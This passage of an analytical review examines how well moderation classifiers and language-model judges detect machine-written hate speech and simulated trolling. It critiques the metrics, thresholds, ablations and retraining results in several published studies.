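|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with a written definition | Becker and colleagues | 91.8% | 18% | 0.865 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Zhang and colleagues | 80.6% | 7% | 0.855 |
| OpenAI Moderation, older model | Shen and colleagues | 89.6% | 19% | 0.849 |
| TweetHate | Shen and colleagues | 80.8% | 8% | 0.848 |
| OpenAI Moderation, newer model | Becker and colleagues | 85.4% | 16% | 0.838 |
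| LFTW | Shen and colleagues | 84.5% | 19% | 0.818 |
| Perspective | Shen and colleagues | 86.7% | 22% | 0.818 |
| HSBERT | Shen and colleagues | 89.5% | 31% | 0.795 |
| Detoxify, original | Shen and colleagues | 85.8% | 28% | 0.785 |
| BERT-HateXplain | Shen and colleagues | 81.4% | 30% | 0.755 |
| Detoxify, unbiased | Shen and colleagues | 76.0% | 29% | 0.724 |

Vidgen and colleagues trained the LFTW classifier against people who tried to trick it. TweetHate, HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain are open classifiers trained largely on social media posts. Shen and colleagues report macro F1 for each detector, and the four highest scores were for TweetHate (0.864), OpenAI's service (0.852), LFTW (0.825) and Perspective (0.821).

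Perspective and OpenAI's service detected nearly 90% of this hate speech but at most 26% of Lee's trolling comments. The two tests differ in the kind of harm, whether there is a thread, the generators and the thresholds, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of personas. It shows, however, that a detection rate of 13.5% is far from typical of machine-written harmful text.

The newer detectors are barely better than the old ones on this set. Llama Guard 3 has almost the same results as TweetHate, and OpenAI's newer model does no better than its older one. GPT-5-mini has the highest F1, but it flagged 18% of the harmless texts. Becker and colleagues used it as a judge that followed a written definition of hate speech, much like a detector that reads a policy. Small differences in the table don't mean much, partly because Becker and colleagues chose the newer OpenAI model's threshold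 to suit these same texts, which inflates its results.

Overall results also hide differences between target groups. Llama Guard 3 detected 85.1% of the hate about religious groups but 73.0% of the hate about sexual orientation. Perspective's weaknesses depended on whether a person or a machine had written the text. On posts by real people, it scored 0.804 for text about gay people and 0.757 for text about straight people. On the machine-written text, it scored lower for text about gay people (0.667) than for text about straight people (0.834). So a test on synthetic text can give the wrong idea of which groups a detector protects least.

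### The drop on GPT-4's text

Perspective's macro F1 fell from 0.878 on text by GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on text by GPT-4, and that of OpenAI's older moderation model fell from 0.905 to 0.658. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors struggle with hate speech from newer models, which could be read to mean that the detectors missed it.

Perspective scored lower on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's because it flagged more of the harmless ones. It correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, many of which contain swearing. It detected a slightly larger share of the hateful texts in GPT-4's set than in GPT-3.5's. The GPT-4 set has 321 hateful and 726 harmless texts, and with that many false positives, Perspective could reach a macro F1 of 0.621 only if it detected about 98% of the hateful texts. The same calculation gives about 94% for GPT-3.5.

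TweetHate's score declined only slightly, from 0.840 to 0.824, so the problem isn't common to all detectors. In both this study and Lee's, a well-known detector does badly on text by a capable OpenAI model, but in Lee's it misses harmful comments, while here it flags harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would help catch the harmful comments missed in Lee's study, but would make the false positives here worse.

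Becker and colleagues reran the detectors on Shen's texts and found the same drop from GPT-3.5's text to GPT-4's. Perspective's score fell from 0.933 to 0.613, and that of OpenAI's newer model fell from 0.941 to 0.658. However, they appear to use F1 for hateful texts only, since their overall scores match the precision and detection rates they report. F1 for hateful texts tends to fall as the share of hateful texts falls, and that share is 72% for GPT-3.5 but 31% for GPT-4. If Perspective had kept its GPT-3.5 detection and false positive rates, its score would still have dropped from 0.93 to about 0.80. Extra false positives account for the rest of the drop to 0.613.

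The different measures probably also explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Becker and colleagues report that most detectors scored lower on posts by real people than Shen and colleagues had found, often by 0.1 or more. Hateful posts are probably a minority in that collection, which would make F1 for hateful texts lower than macro F1 even if the detectors made the same decisions.

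### The replication's new texts

Becker and colleagues also generated new texts with nine models. They conclude that detectors still do significantly worse on text from newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. Their new texts can't support this, because they include no hate speech from either model. The evidence about GPT-4 comes from Shen's older texts, and there is no evidence about hate speech from GPT-5.

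OpenAI's newer moderation model led on the new set with an F1 of 0.891, followed by Perspective with 0.835. Sharing a maker with the judge does not seem to explain the lead by itself, because OpenAI's older moderation model did not gain too. Becker and colleagues give it a score of 0.824, slightly below its 0.838 on Shen's texts. The newer model may be better on this text, or it may resemble GPT-5-mini more closely than the older one does. Human labels would settle which explanation is right.

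The study also reports that nearly every detector wrongly flagged harmless statements about gay people, including one by a speaker who is glad to be gay. According to the paper, Perspective made 87 correct flags and 508 wrong ones for this group. Those 595 flagged texts can't all come from Shen's set, which the results are supposed to describe, because each group was the subject of only 324 requests. Becker and colleagues suspect that their choice of thresholds caused the over-flagging, since it disappeared when they used the original results. Detectors may well over-flag text about gay people, but these figures are too doubtful to show how often.

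### Newer detectors and persona-written text

Nobody appears to have tested Llama Guard 3 or a current policy-reading model as a detector on a set of both harmful and harmless persona-written texts. The same may be true of OpenAI's newer moderation model. Lee and colleagues may have used that model, but they don't say which version of OpenAI's service they used, and they scored only harmful comments.

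Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's service on persona-written text only as judges. Comparing each one's votes with the human labels for the 400 checked texts would be a small but useful test.

Lee's model judges labeled nearly all of GPT-4o's persona comments harmful. This suggests that a policy-reading detector could catch most of these comments if, like the judges, it had a definition that covered trolling and saw the whole conversation. But such a detector might also flag many ordinary comments.

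Kumar's models and GPT-4o-mini both achieved high detection rates partly by flagging a lot of harmless text. When Zhang and colleagues tested their judges on HateXplain's posts by real people, GPT-4o-mini detected 97.9% of the hateful posts, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 45% of the harmless ones. The rates were 88.9% and about 26% for Llama Guard 3, and 76.0% and about 22% for OpenAI's service. GPT-4o-mini is no longer a recent model, and its prompt contained only a one-sentence definition, so a newer model with a detailed policy could do better.

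The detectors in these studies are also being retired. Becker and colleagues note that OpenAI has deprecated its older moderation model. Jigsaw still runs Perspective but stopped accepting access requests after February 2026 and won't help users move to another tool when the service closes. After the closure, nobody will be able to score new persona-written text with Perspective or check its earlier scores. This particularly affects Lee's results, because Perspective accounts for about half of the gap between simulated and human trolling.

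The Llama Guard results will be easier to check because anyone can download those models, and Lee and colleagues give the exact versions. Their simulated comments are also public, so other researchers could run newer detectors on them. They would also need to score harmless comments from the same threads to learn more than Lee's team did. Researchers who already have access to Perspective can use it for this until the end of December.

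## Why detectors miss it, and what retraining shows

A detector can fail to flag a comment because the harm is subtle or depends on the thread. The detector is less at fault if the harm falls outside its policy, the comment isn't harmful, or the input has an unfamiliar format. Older benchmarks may also look easy only because they leaked into the detectors' training data. Lee and colleagues favour subtlety and context as the explanation, but they ran no experiment that could separate these possibilities.

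### Harm outside the policy

*Researching online abuse* (Hardaker, 2013) identified the six trolling strategies in 80 million words of online discussion and gave a short example of each. *Towards Effective Counter-Responses* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2024) used them to label the 875 real Reddit comments in ELF-HP. The table compares the strategies with what two of the detectors look for. Its last two columns are judgements based on the published definitions, not test results.

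| Strategy | Hardaker's example | Share of ELF-HP | Within the OpenAI categories that Lee counted? | Likely to get a high toxicity score from Perspective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | threatening to abduct or kill someone | 21% | yes | yes |
| Shocking | writing on a child's memorial page that the child deserved to die | 14% | usually | yes |
| Endangering | suggesting something dangerous as fun | 6% | seldom | seldom |
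| Antipathy | telling a pop star's fans that the star is lame | 35% | sometimes | often |
| Hypocriticism | mocking a typing error in a misspelt reply | 6% | seldom | often |
| Digression | telling a Darwin group to find Jesus | 19% | no | no |

Hardaker's example of digression also works in reverse, with someone telling a Christian group to read Darwin. Neither remark breaks a rule against hate or harassment, and each would be on topic in the other group. In one of the real digressions in ELF-HP, a user responds to a question about the best cut of steak by saying they don't eat steak and prefer crab, and asks what country the other person is from. Moderators might find this tiresome, but few would want a hate speech detector to flag it.

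It is unclear whether some trolling strategies fall within what the detectors are meant to catch. The definition of harassment that Lee and colleagues adapted from OpenAI's researchers includes content designed to annoy individuals in real life, which could be read broadly to cover a lot of trolling. Perspective has a broader target, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks, but Lee's team used only the general toxicity score. The seven OpenAI scores they counted also excluded self-harm, so a comment encouraging self-harm could score high in that category and still count as missed.

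A simple formula shows how much the policy could matter. Let q be the share of test comments that fall within a detector's policy, r the detection rate on those comments, and f the share of the remaining comments that the detector flags. The overall detection rate is

R = q r + (1 − q) f,

which gives

r = [R − (1 − q) f] / q.

OpenAI's service flagged about 18% of GPT-4o's trolling comments, so R = 0.18. Nobody has measured q or f for these comments, so the values below are hypothetical and assume f = 0.05.

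| Share within policy (q) | Detection rate within policy (r) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 |

If the policy covers every comment, the detector performs very poorly. If the policy covers a fifth of them (q = 0.2) and the detector flags 5% of the comments outside it (f = 0.05), the detector catches 70% of what it should (r = 0.70). That is close to its 68% on CADD, a collection of abusive comments by real users. At the same f, q must be at least about 0.14, because a lower q would require r to exceed 1. The estimate of r also depends on f. If q is 0.3, r is 0.60 when the detector flags nothing outside its policy, but 0.25 when it flags 15% of those comments.

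Two or three people could settle this by sorting a few hundred of Lee's public comments into two groups according to OpenAI's written policy. The sorting would give q directly, and the detector's results on the two groups would give r and f.

OpenAI's policy probably explains much of the low score on trolling in general, but the mix of strategies doesn't explain why simulated trolling scores lower than real trolling. Aggression and shocking, the two strategies most clearly within the policy, make up 35% of ELF-HP and about a third of the simulated comments. Yet OpenAI's service flagged 31% of ELF-HP and 18% of GPT-4o's comments. One possible reason is that GPT-4o's aggression is often too mild to count as harassment, so the policy covers fewer of the simulated comments even though they are labeled with the same strategies.

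### Harm that depends on the thread

Paakki points out that trolling is hard to moderate partly because it isn't always openly hostile. In ELF-HP, 523 of the 875 comments use one of the three strategies that Lee and colleagues class as covert: antipathy, hypocriticism and digression. About half of the simulated comments do, so the simulated set should, if anything, contain less covert trolling than ELF-HP.

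Missing context may also help explain the gap. To build ELF-HP, the team looked for posts with downvoted top-level comments, had GPT-3.5 pick out likely trolls, and showed the results to annotators along with the forum name, title and post. The annotators skipped anything unclear, so every comment in ELF-HP was recognisable as trolling from the same fields that the detectors later received. The simulated comments answer another user's comment, which the detectors apparently never saw and which a reader may need in order to judge the reply.

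Using GPT-3.5 as a filter probably also made ELF-HP easier than ordinary trolling, since it removed whatever a language model couldn't recognise.

Lee's team could test the effect of the missing comment by adding it and running the detectors again. They could also show people exactly what the detectors received, to separate missing information from subtle wording. The detector has a real weakness if it misses harm that readers recognise, but the test is at fault if readers can't recognise the harm either.

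Lee's paper argues that the missed comments are subtle because many of them lie close to known harmful content on a t-SNE map. But embeddings largely reflect a text's subject, so a friendly comment from the same thread might lie just as close. The team could have checked this by adding the harmless comments from the human study to the map.

The input format may also have hidden some of the harm. Trolling comments in ELF-HP average 98 characters, or 290 with the forum name, title and post, so this context makes up about two thirds of the detector's input. If a classifier gives the whole text one score, a harmless post may lower the score of a nasty comment. Posts in ELF-HP are at most 512 characters long, but Lee and colleagues mention no such limit for the threads used for the simulated comments, so the effect may be larger for those comments.

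Llama Guard may also be less familiar with forum threads than the other detectors. Zhang and colleagues describe version 3 as a classifier for prompts to an AI model and the model's responses. Scoring each simulated comment alone, the comment with its post, and the post alone would show how much the format matters for each detector.

### Wrong labels and leaked benchmarks

Mislabelling explains little of the low detection rate for trolling, if one accepts Lee's definition of harm. The model judges labelled about 97% of GPT-4o's comments harmful. If the other 3% were harmless and OpenAI's service flagged none of them, excluding them would raise its detection rate only from 18% to 18.6%.

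Other readers might judge the comments differently, however. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Lee's five readers were all between 25 and 34, so an older group might have found fewer of the comments harmful.

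In the abuse setting, wrong labels could matter much more. Lee and colleagues report how often each model refused but don't say whether they removed the refusals before running the detectors. If all of Llama's refusals, 17.3% of its output, stayed in the data and no detector flagged them, the detectors' average on its actual comments would be 55.5% instead of 45.9%. That would close more than half of the gap with CADD's 63.2%. Perspective flagged too many of GPT-4o's comments for leftover refusals to close more than half of that model's gap. The DeepSeek model refused 8.5% of requests, so under the same assumption its average would rise only from 34.5% to 37.7%, and most of its gap must have another cause.

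Leakage is a poor explanation for the trolling results. The detectors missed 71% of the comments in ELF-HP, so even if their training data included those comments, they can't have learned much from them. Leakage is a more plausible explanation for the results on the older hate speech sets, where some detectors score above 95%.

Zhang and colleagues' results include a possible example of leakage. Cardiff-RoBERTa, a classifier trained on 13 English hate speech datasets, has an F1 of 90.8% on Davidson, a well-known set of tweets, but between 68.8% and 82.7% on three other benchmarks. If Davidson was one of the 13, the high score is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle new tweets. A direct test for leakage would be to collect recent posts, label them by a benchmark's original instructions, and see whether the detector does worse on them than on the benchmark.

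### Equal false positive rates

All these tests need harmless comments too, so that testers can compare detectors at equal false positive rates. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.2, detector A flags 20% of harmful comments and 4% of harmless ones, while detector B flags 35% and 15%. If testers lowered A's threshold until it also flagged 15% of harmless comments, it might flag 45% of harmful ones, which would make A the better detector. B's higher detection rate at 0.2 would then only show that 0.2 is a stricter threshold for A than for B.

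To avoid this problem, a tester can run each detector on harmless comments from the same threads and choose the threshold at which it flags, say, 5% of them. The tester can then fairly compare detection rates at those thresholds. This requires a reasonable number of harmless comments. If a detector flags 5 out of 100, its true false positive rate could be from about 2% to 11%. If it flags 50 out of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6.5%.

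The harmless comments should come from both people and personas. A detector might give lower scores to machine-written text in general, perhaps because it contains less slang and swearing. If OpenAI's service flagged 10% of harmless comments by real users and only 3% of harmless persona comments, part of the drop from 31% to 18% would reflect this difference rather than how well the simulated users hide their intentions. Separate thresholds for the two sources would remove the difference.

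Some language models return only a yes or no, which leaves no threshold to adjust. For those, a tester can report both rates and compare the model with other detectors set to the same false positive rate.

### Retraining on persona-written hate speech

Retraining is another way to check why detectors miss persona-written text. Training on this text should help them detect hate speech by real people if they miss it because they fail to recognize some kinds of hate speech. If they miss it only because machine-written text is unusual, training should help mainly on other machine-written text.

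Zhang and colleagues trained several kinds of model on their 67,452 persona-written texts, half of them labelled hateful. They tested the models on Shen's machine-written set and on three sets written by real people: HateXplain, Davidson and Measuring Hate Speech. Their main result is for Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, whose average F1 across the four sets rose from 70.7% to 78.4%. The table separates the machine-written set from the other three, whose averages are calculated from the published scores.

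| Model | Machine-written: before → after | Human-written average: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, original | 75.4 → 86.8 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 78.1 → 87.1 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
| LFTW | 79.4 → 87.8 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 → 87.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 → 85.8 | 68.2 → 75.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.5 → 86.1 | 37.3 → 76.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.9 → 83.4 | 30.9 → 69.7 |
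| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24.6 → 83.4 | 4.0 → 62.1 |

The first four models, which were already detectors, gained on average about 8 points on the machine-written set and half a point on human-written text. Some of their scores on human-written text fell, including LFTW's on HateXplain (from 72.4% to 69.2%) and Cardiff-RoBERTa's on Davidson (from 90.8% to 84.6%). Zhang and colleagues report significant improvements for all four detectors, but they tested the average over all four sets, which doesn't show the difference between machine-written and human-written text.

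These results suggest that the detectors mostly learned to recognise machine-written hate speech. That is useful for a platform with a lot of such text, but it doesn't support the idea that persona-written text reveals large gaps in how detectors handle text from real users. Shen's set also covers the same 34 identity groups as the training texts, which makes it the easiest of the four tests to improve on.

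The general language models also improved on human-written text, by almost 8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and much more for the smaller ones. But they had far more to learn about the task. Qwen's initial F1 of 4.0% suggests that it answered "no" to nearly everything. Almost any balanced set of labelled examples might have taught it to say "yes" more often, and the higher F1 could reflect that rather than a better understanding of hate speech. Zhang and colleagues needed a control, such as the same models trained on an equal number of human-written posts, and a comparison at equal false positive rates.

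The models may also have learned mainly to imitate the judges that labelled the training texts. Without any retraining, two of those judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, average 79.7% and 80.8% on the four sets. The best retrained models come close, at around 78% to 79%. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a quarter of the hateful texts in the full corpus, so it learned partly from the judges' labels on its own writing. A cheap small model that copies a large one is useful, but any suitable text could be used to train it, with or without personas.

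DeBERTa-v3, a small language model with no previous training in hate speech detection, provides stronger evidence in favour of persona-written text. After training on Zhang's data, it averaged 73.7% on the human-written sets. This matches LFTW, for which people spent months writing examples, and is slightly above OpenAI's service (70.1%) and Llama Guard 3 (70.6%). The lead over those two depends on the Measuring Hate Speech set, and both beat DeBERTa on HateXplain. Still, a model would be unlikely to do this well on real people's posts if the persona-written texts had nothing in common with them.

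Zhang and colleagues also used HateXplain to choose their voting rule, but this probably had little effect on the main result. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.8 points on HateXplain, compared with 8.2 on Davidson and 7.2 on Measuring Hate Speech.

Nobody seems to have done the same with trolling. Lee's team could train a detector on their simulated comments and harmless ones from the same threads, then test it on ELF-HP. If it caught more of the real trolls without flagging more harmless comments, it would have learned something about real users from the simulated ones.

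### What the ablations compare

An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributed. Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3 on smaller datasets that varied in the number of generators and identity groups. F1 is again averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Training texts | Generators | Identity groups | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 70.8% |
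| 2,000 | 8 | 34 | 72.6% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 72.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 34 | 74.7% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 76.4% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 10 | 74.3% |
| 34,000 | 8 | 17 | 75.6% |
| 51,000 | 1 | 34 | 76.5% |
| 67,000 | 8 | 34 | 77.6% |

The paper's body text gives different figures for the first six rows, with much smaller gains at 2,000 texts. The table is probably right, because its differences match those in the paper's significance tests.

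With the number of texts held constant, using eight generators instead of one added 6.3 points at 2,000 texts and 4.0 at 10,000. Covering more identity groups added only 1.8 and 2.3 points, respectively. But the paper attributes a 10.2-point gain to group coverage. That figure matches the difference between 2,000 texts about one group and 10,000 texts about 34 groups, so much of the gain could come from having five times as much data.

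The larger sets don't show a clear benefit from more groups either, since the team added texts and groups at the same time. The set of 10,000 texts about five groups gave a better result than 20,000 about ten or 34,000 about 17, although all three sets used eight generators. Perhaps the choice of groups matters more than their number, or the scores vary more between runs than the paper suggests.

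More varied training text did improve results on human-written text. Between the first and third rows, F1 rose from 48.5% to 66.9% on Davidson, from 62.2% to 68.4% on Measuring Hate Speech and from 63.7% to 67.8% on HateXplain. This is decent evidence that a detector learns more general patterns from varied training text than from the same amount of uniform text.

Zhang and colleagues also compared narrow and broad training for the 12 groups on which Qwen did badly. Training on about 2,000 texts about a single group raised Qwen's average F1 on that group's part of Shen's set from 28.1% to 55.6%. Training on the full training set raised it to 79.9%. The team concludes that examples about other groups help. That is likely, but the full training set was also more than 30 times as large. Training on 2,000 texts spread over all 34 groups would have been a fairer comparison.

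The paper presents the personas as the source of the data's variety, but none of its ablations removes them. The experiments vary only the generators, the groups and the amount of text. Eight generators writing about 34 groups without personas might have produced an equally good training set. Testing this would require an equal number of texts from the same models without personas, which would take many more requests to the models that refuse direct ones.

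### New hate topics

Generated text could be especially useful when an event leads to new forms of hate and nobody has yet labelled enough real examples. Zhang and colleagues tested this on New-Wave Hate, an existing benchmark with six topics: anti-Asian hate, ageism, masks, vaccines, the Capitol riot and the war between Russia and Ukraine. They took 200 personas, replaced the identity group in the prompt with one of the topics, and had their judges label the resulting texts. This gave 540 training texts, half hateful and half harmless.

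After training on these few hundred texts, Llama 3.1 8B's F1 on the benchmark rose from 61.0% to 76.7%. Cardiff-RoBERTa rose from 61.1% to 72.7% and LFTW from 63.2% to 69.9%. The retrained Llama outperformed every commercial model in the comparison, the best of which was GPT-4o-mini at 69.8%.

The commercial models' scores, however, again suggest that policy matters. The definition the team gave its judges includes race, ethnicity and origin, but not age, health choices or politics. It therefore covers anti-Asian hate and much of the hate about Russians or Ukrainians, but not hatred of old people, mask wearers, the vaccinated or political opponents. The table averages the published F1 scores for each of these two kinds of topic.

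| Model | Anti-Asian hate and Russia–Ukraine | Ageism, masks, vaccines and Capitol riot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.5% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 78.4% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 66.8% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 66.1% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 80.9% | 71.4% |

On the topics that fit the definition, GPT-4o-mini beats the retrained Llama. Llama leads overall because of its results on the other four topics. If the team gave the commercial models the same definition as the judges, those models may have just followed it. OpenAI's service has its own policy, but its hate categories likewise cover attacks on people's identity. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to detectors missing some kinds of hate, and do not consider that the definition may exclude those kinds. Adding age, health choices and politics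 to the definition and running the models again would be an easy way to test this.

Some of the figures also conflict. The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 3% of the hateful texts about ageism and masks, 5% of those about vaccines and 1% of those about the Capitol riot. With a detection rate of 5%, F1 can be at most 9.5%, but the published F1 scores for these topics range from 28.2% to 42.3%.

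The topics weren't new to the generators either. The events mostly date from 2020 to 2022, and models released in 2024 or later were probably trained on a lot of text about them. In the first days of a real crisis, a generator's training data wouldn't include the new slang or targets, so someone would have to describe them in the prompt. A fairer test would use a generator whose training ended before the event.

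### Training on other synthetic text

Two studies from 2025 show how much the results of retraining depend on the generator and the type of harm. *ToxiLab* (Hui, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained small classifiers with synthetic text from Mistral, an open model. It also gave Mistral extra training on examples of hate, violence and sexual content. Text from the retrained Mistral raised the classifiers' F1 from 0.534 to 0.835 for sexual content and from 0.608 to 0.672 for hate. For self-harm, which was not in the extra training, F1 fell from 0.560 to 0.541. The generator apparently became more useful mainly for the kinds of harm covered in its extra training.

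Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) included the human baseline that Zhang's study lacks in *Synthetic vs. Gold*. They trained a small classifier to recognise harmful messages in the role-played WhatsApp chats, using the teenagers' messages, the same messages with labels from a model, or chats that a model had generated from the same four scenarios. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on 439 of the teenagers' messages that were not used in training.

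| Training data | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated chats, same amount as the human data | 73.4% | 70.2% | 52.2% |
| Generated chats, twice the amount | 75.8% | 70.4% | 54.2% |
| Teenagers' messages with the model's labels | 79.1% | 77.9% | 75.2% |

Trained on the teenagers' messages with human labels, the classifier reached 81.5% accuracy. Trained on Llama's chats, it reached 75.8%, which Kazemi and colleagues describe as close. But 69.7% of the test messages are harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score 69.7%. Measured from that baseline, Llama's chats gave about half the improvement that human data did, GPT-4o's gave almost none, and Grok's brought accuracy below the baseline. Llama's chats also came closest to the teenagers' level of abuse in the team's later comparison.

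The last row of the table helps to separate the effect of the labels from that of the text. Replacing human labels with Llama's lowered performance by 2.4 points. Replacing the teenagers' messages with Llama's, while keeping the dataset the same size, lowered it by a further 5.7. Llama's text therefore accounts for more of the drop than its labels do. A similar experiment on Zhang's data, with the six judges labelling real posts, would show whether the persona-written texts add anything beyond the judges' labels.

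Classifiers trained on generated chats often exceeded 90% accuracy on other generated messages, while accuracy on the teenagers' messages usually stayed below 83%. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the generated chats are less diverse than the real ones. In Lee's study, by contrast, simulated comments were harder to detect than real ones.

The classifier reached 73.7% with only a fifth of the teenagers' messages (about 350), slightly more than it reached with 1,753 messages written by Llama.
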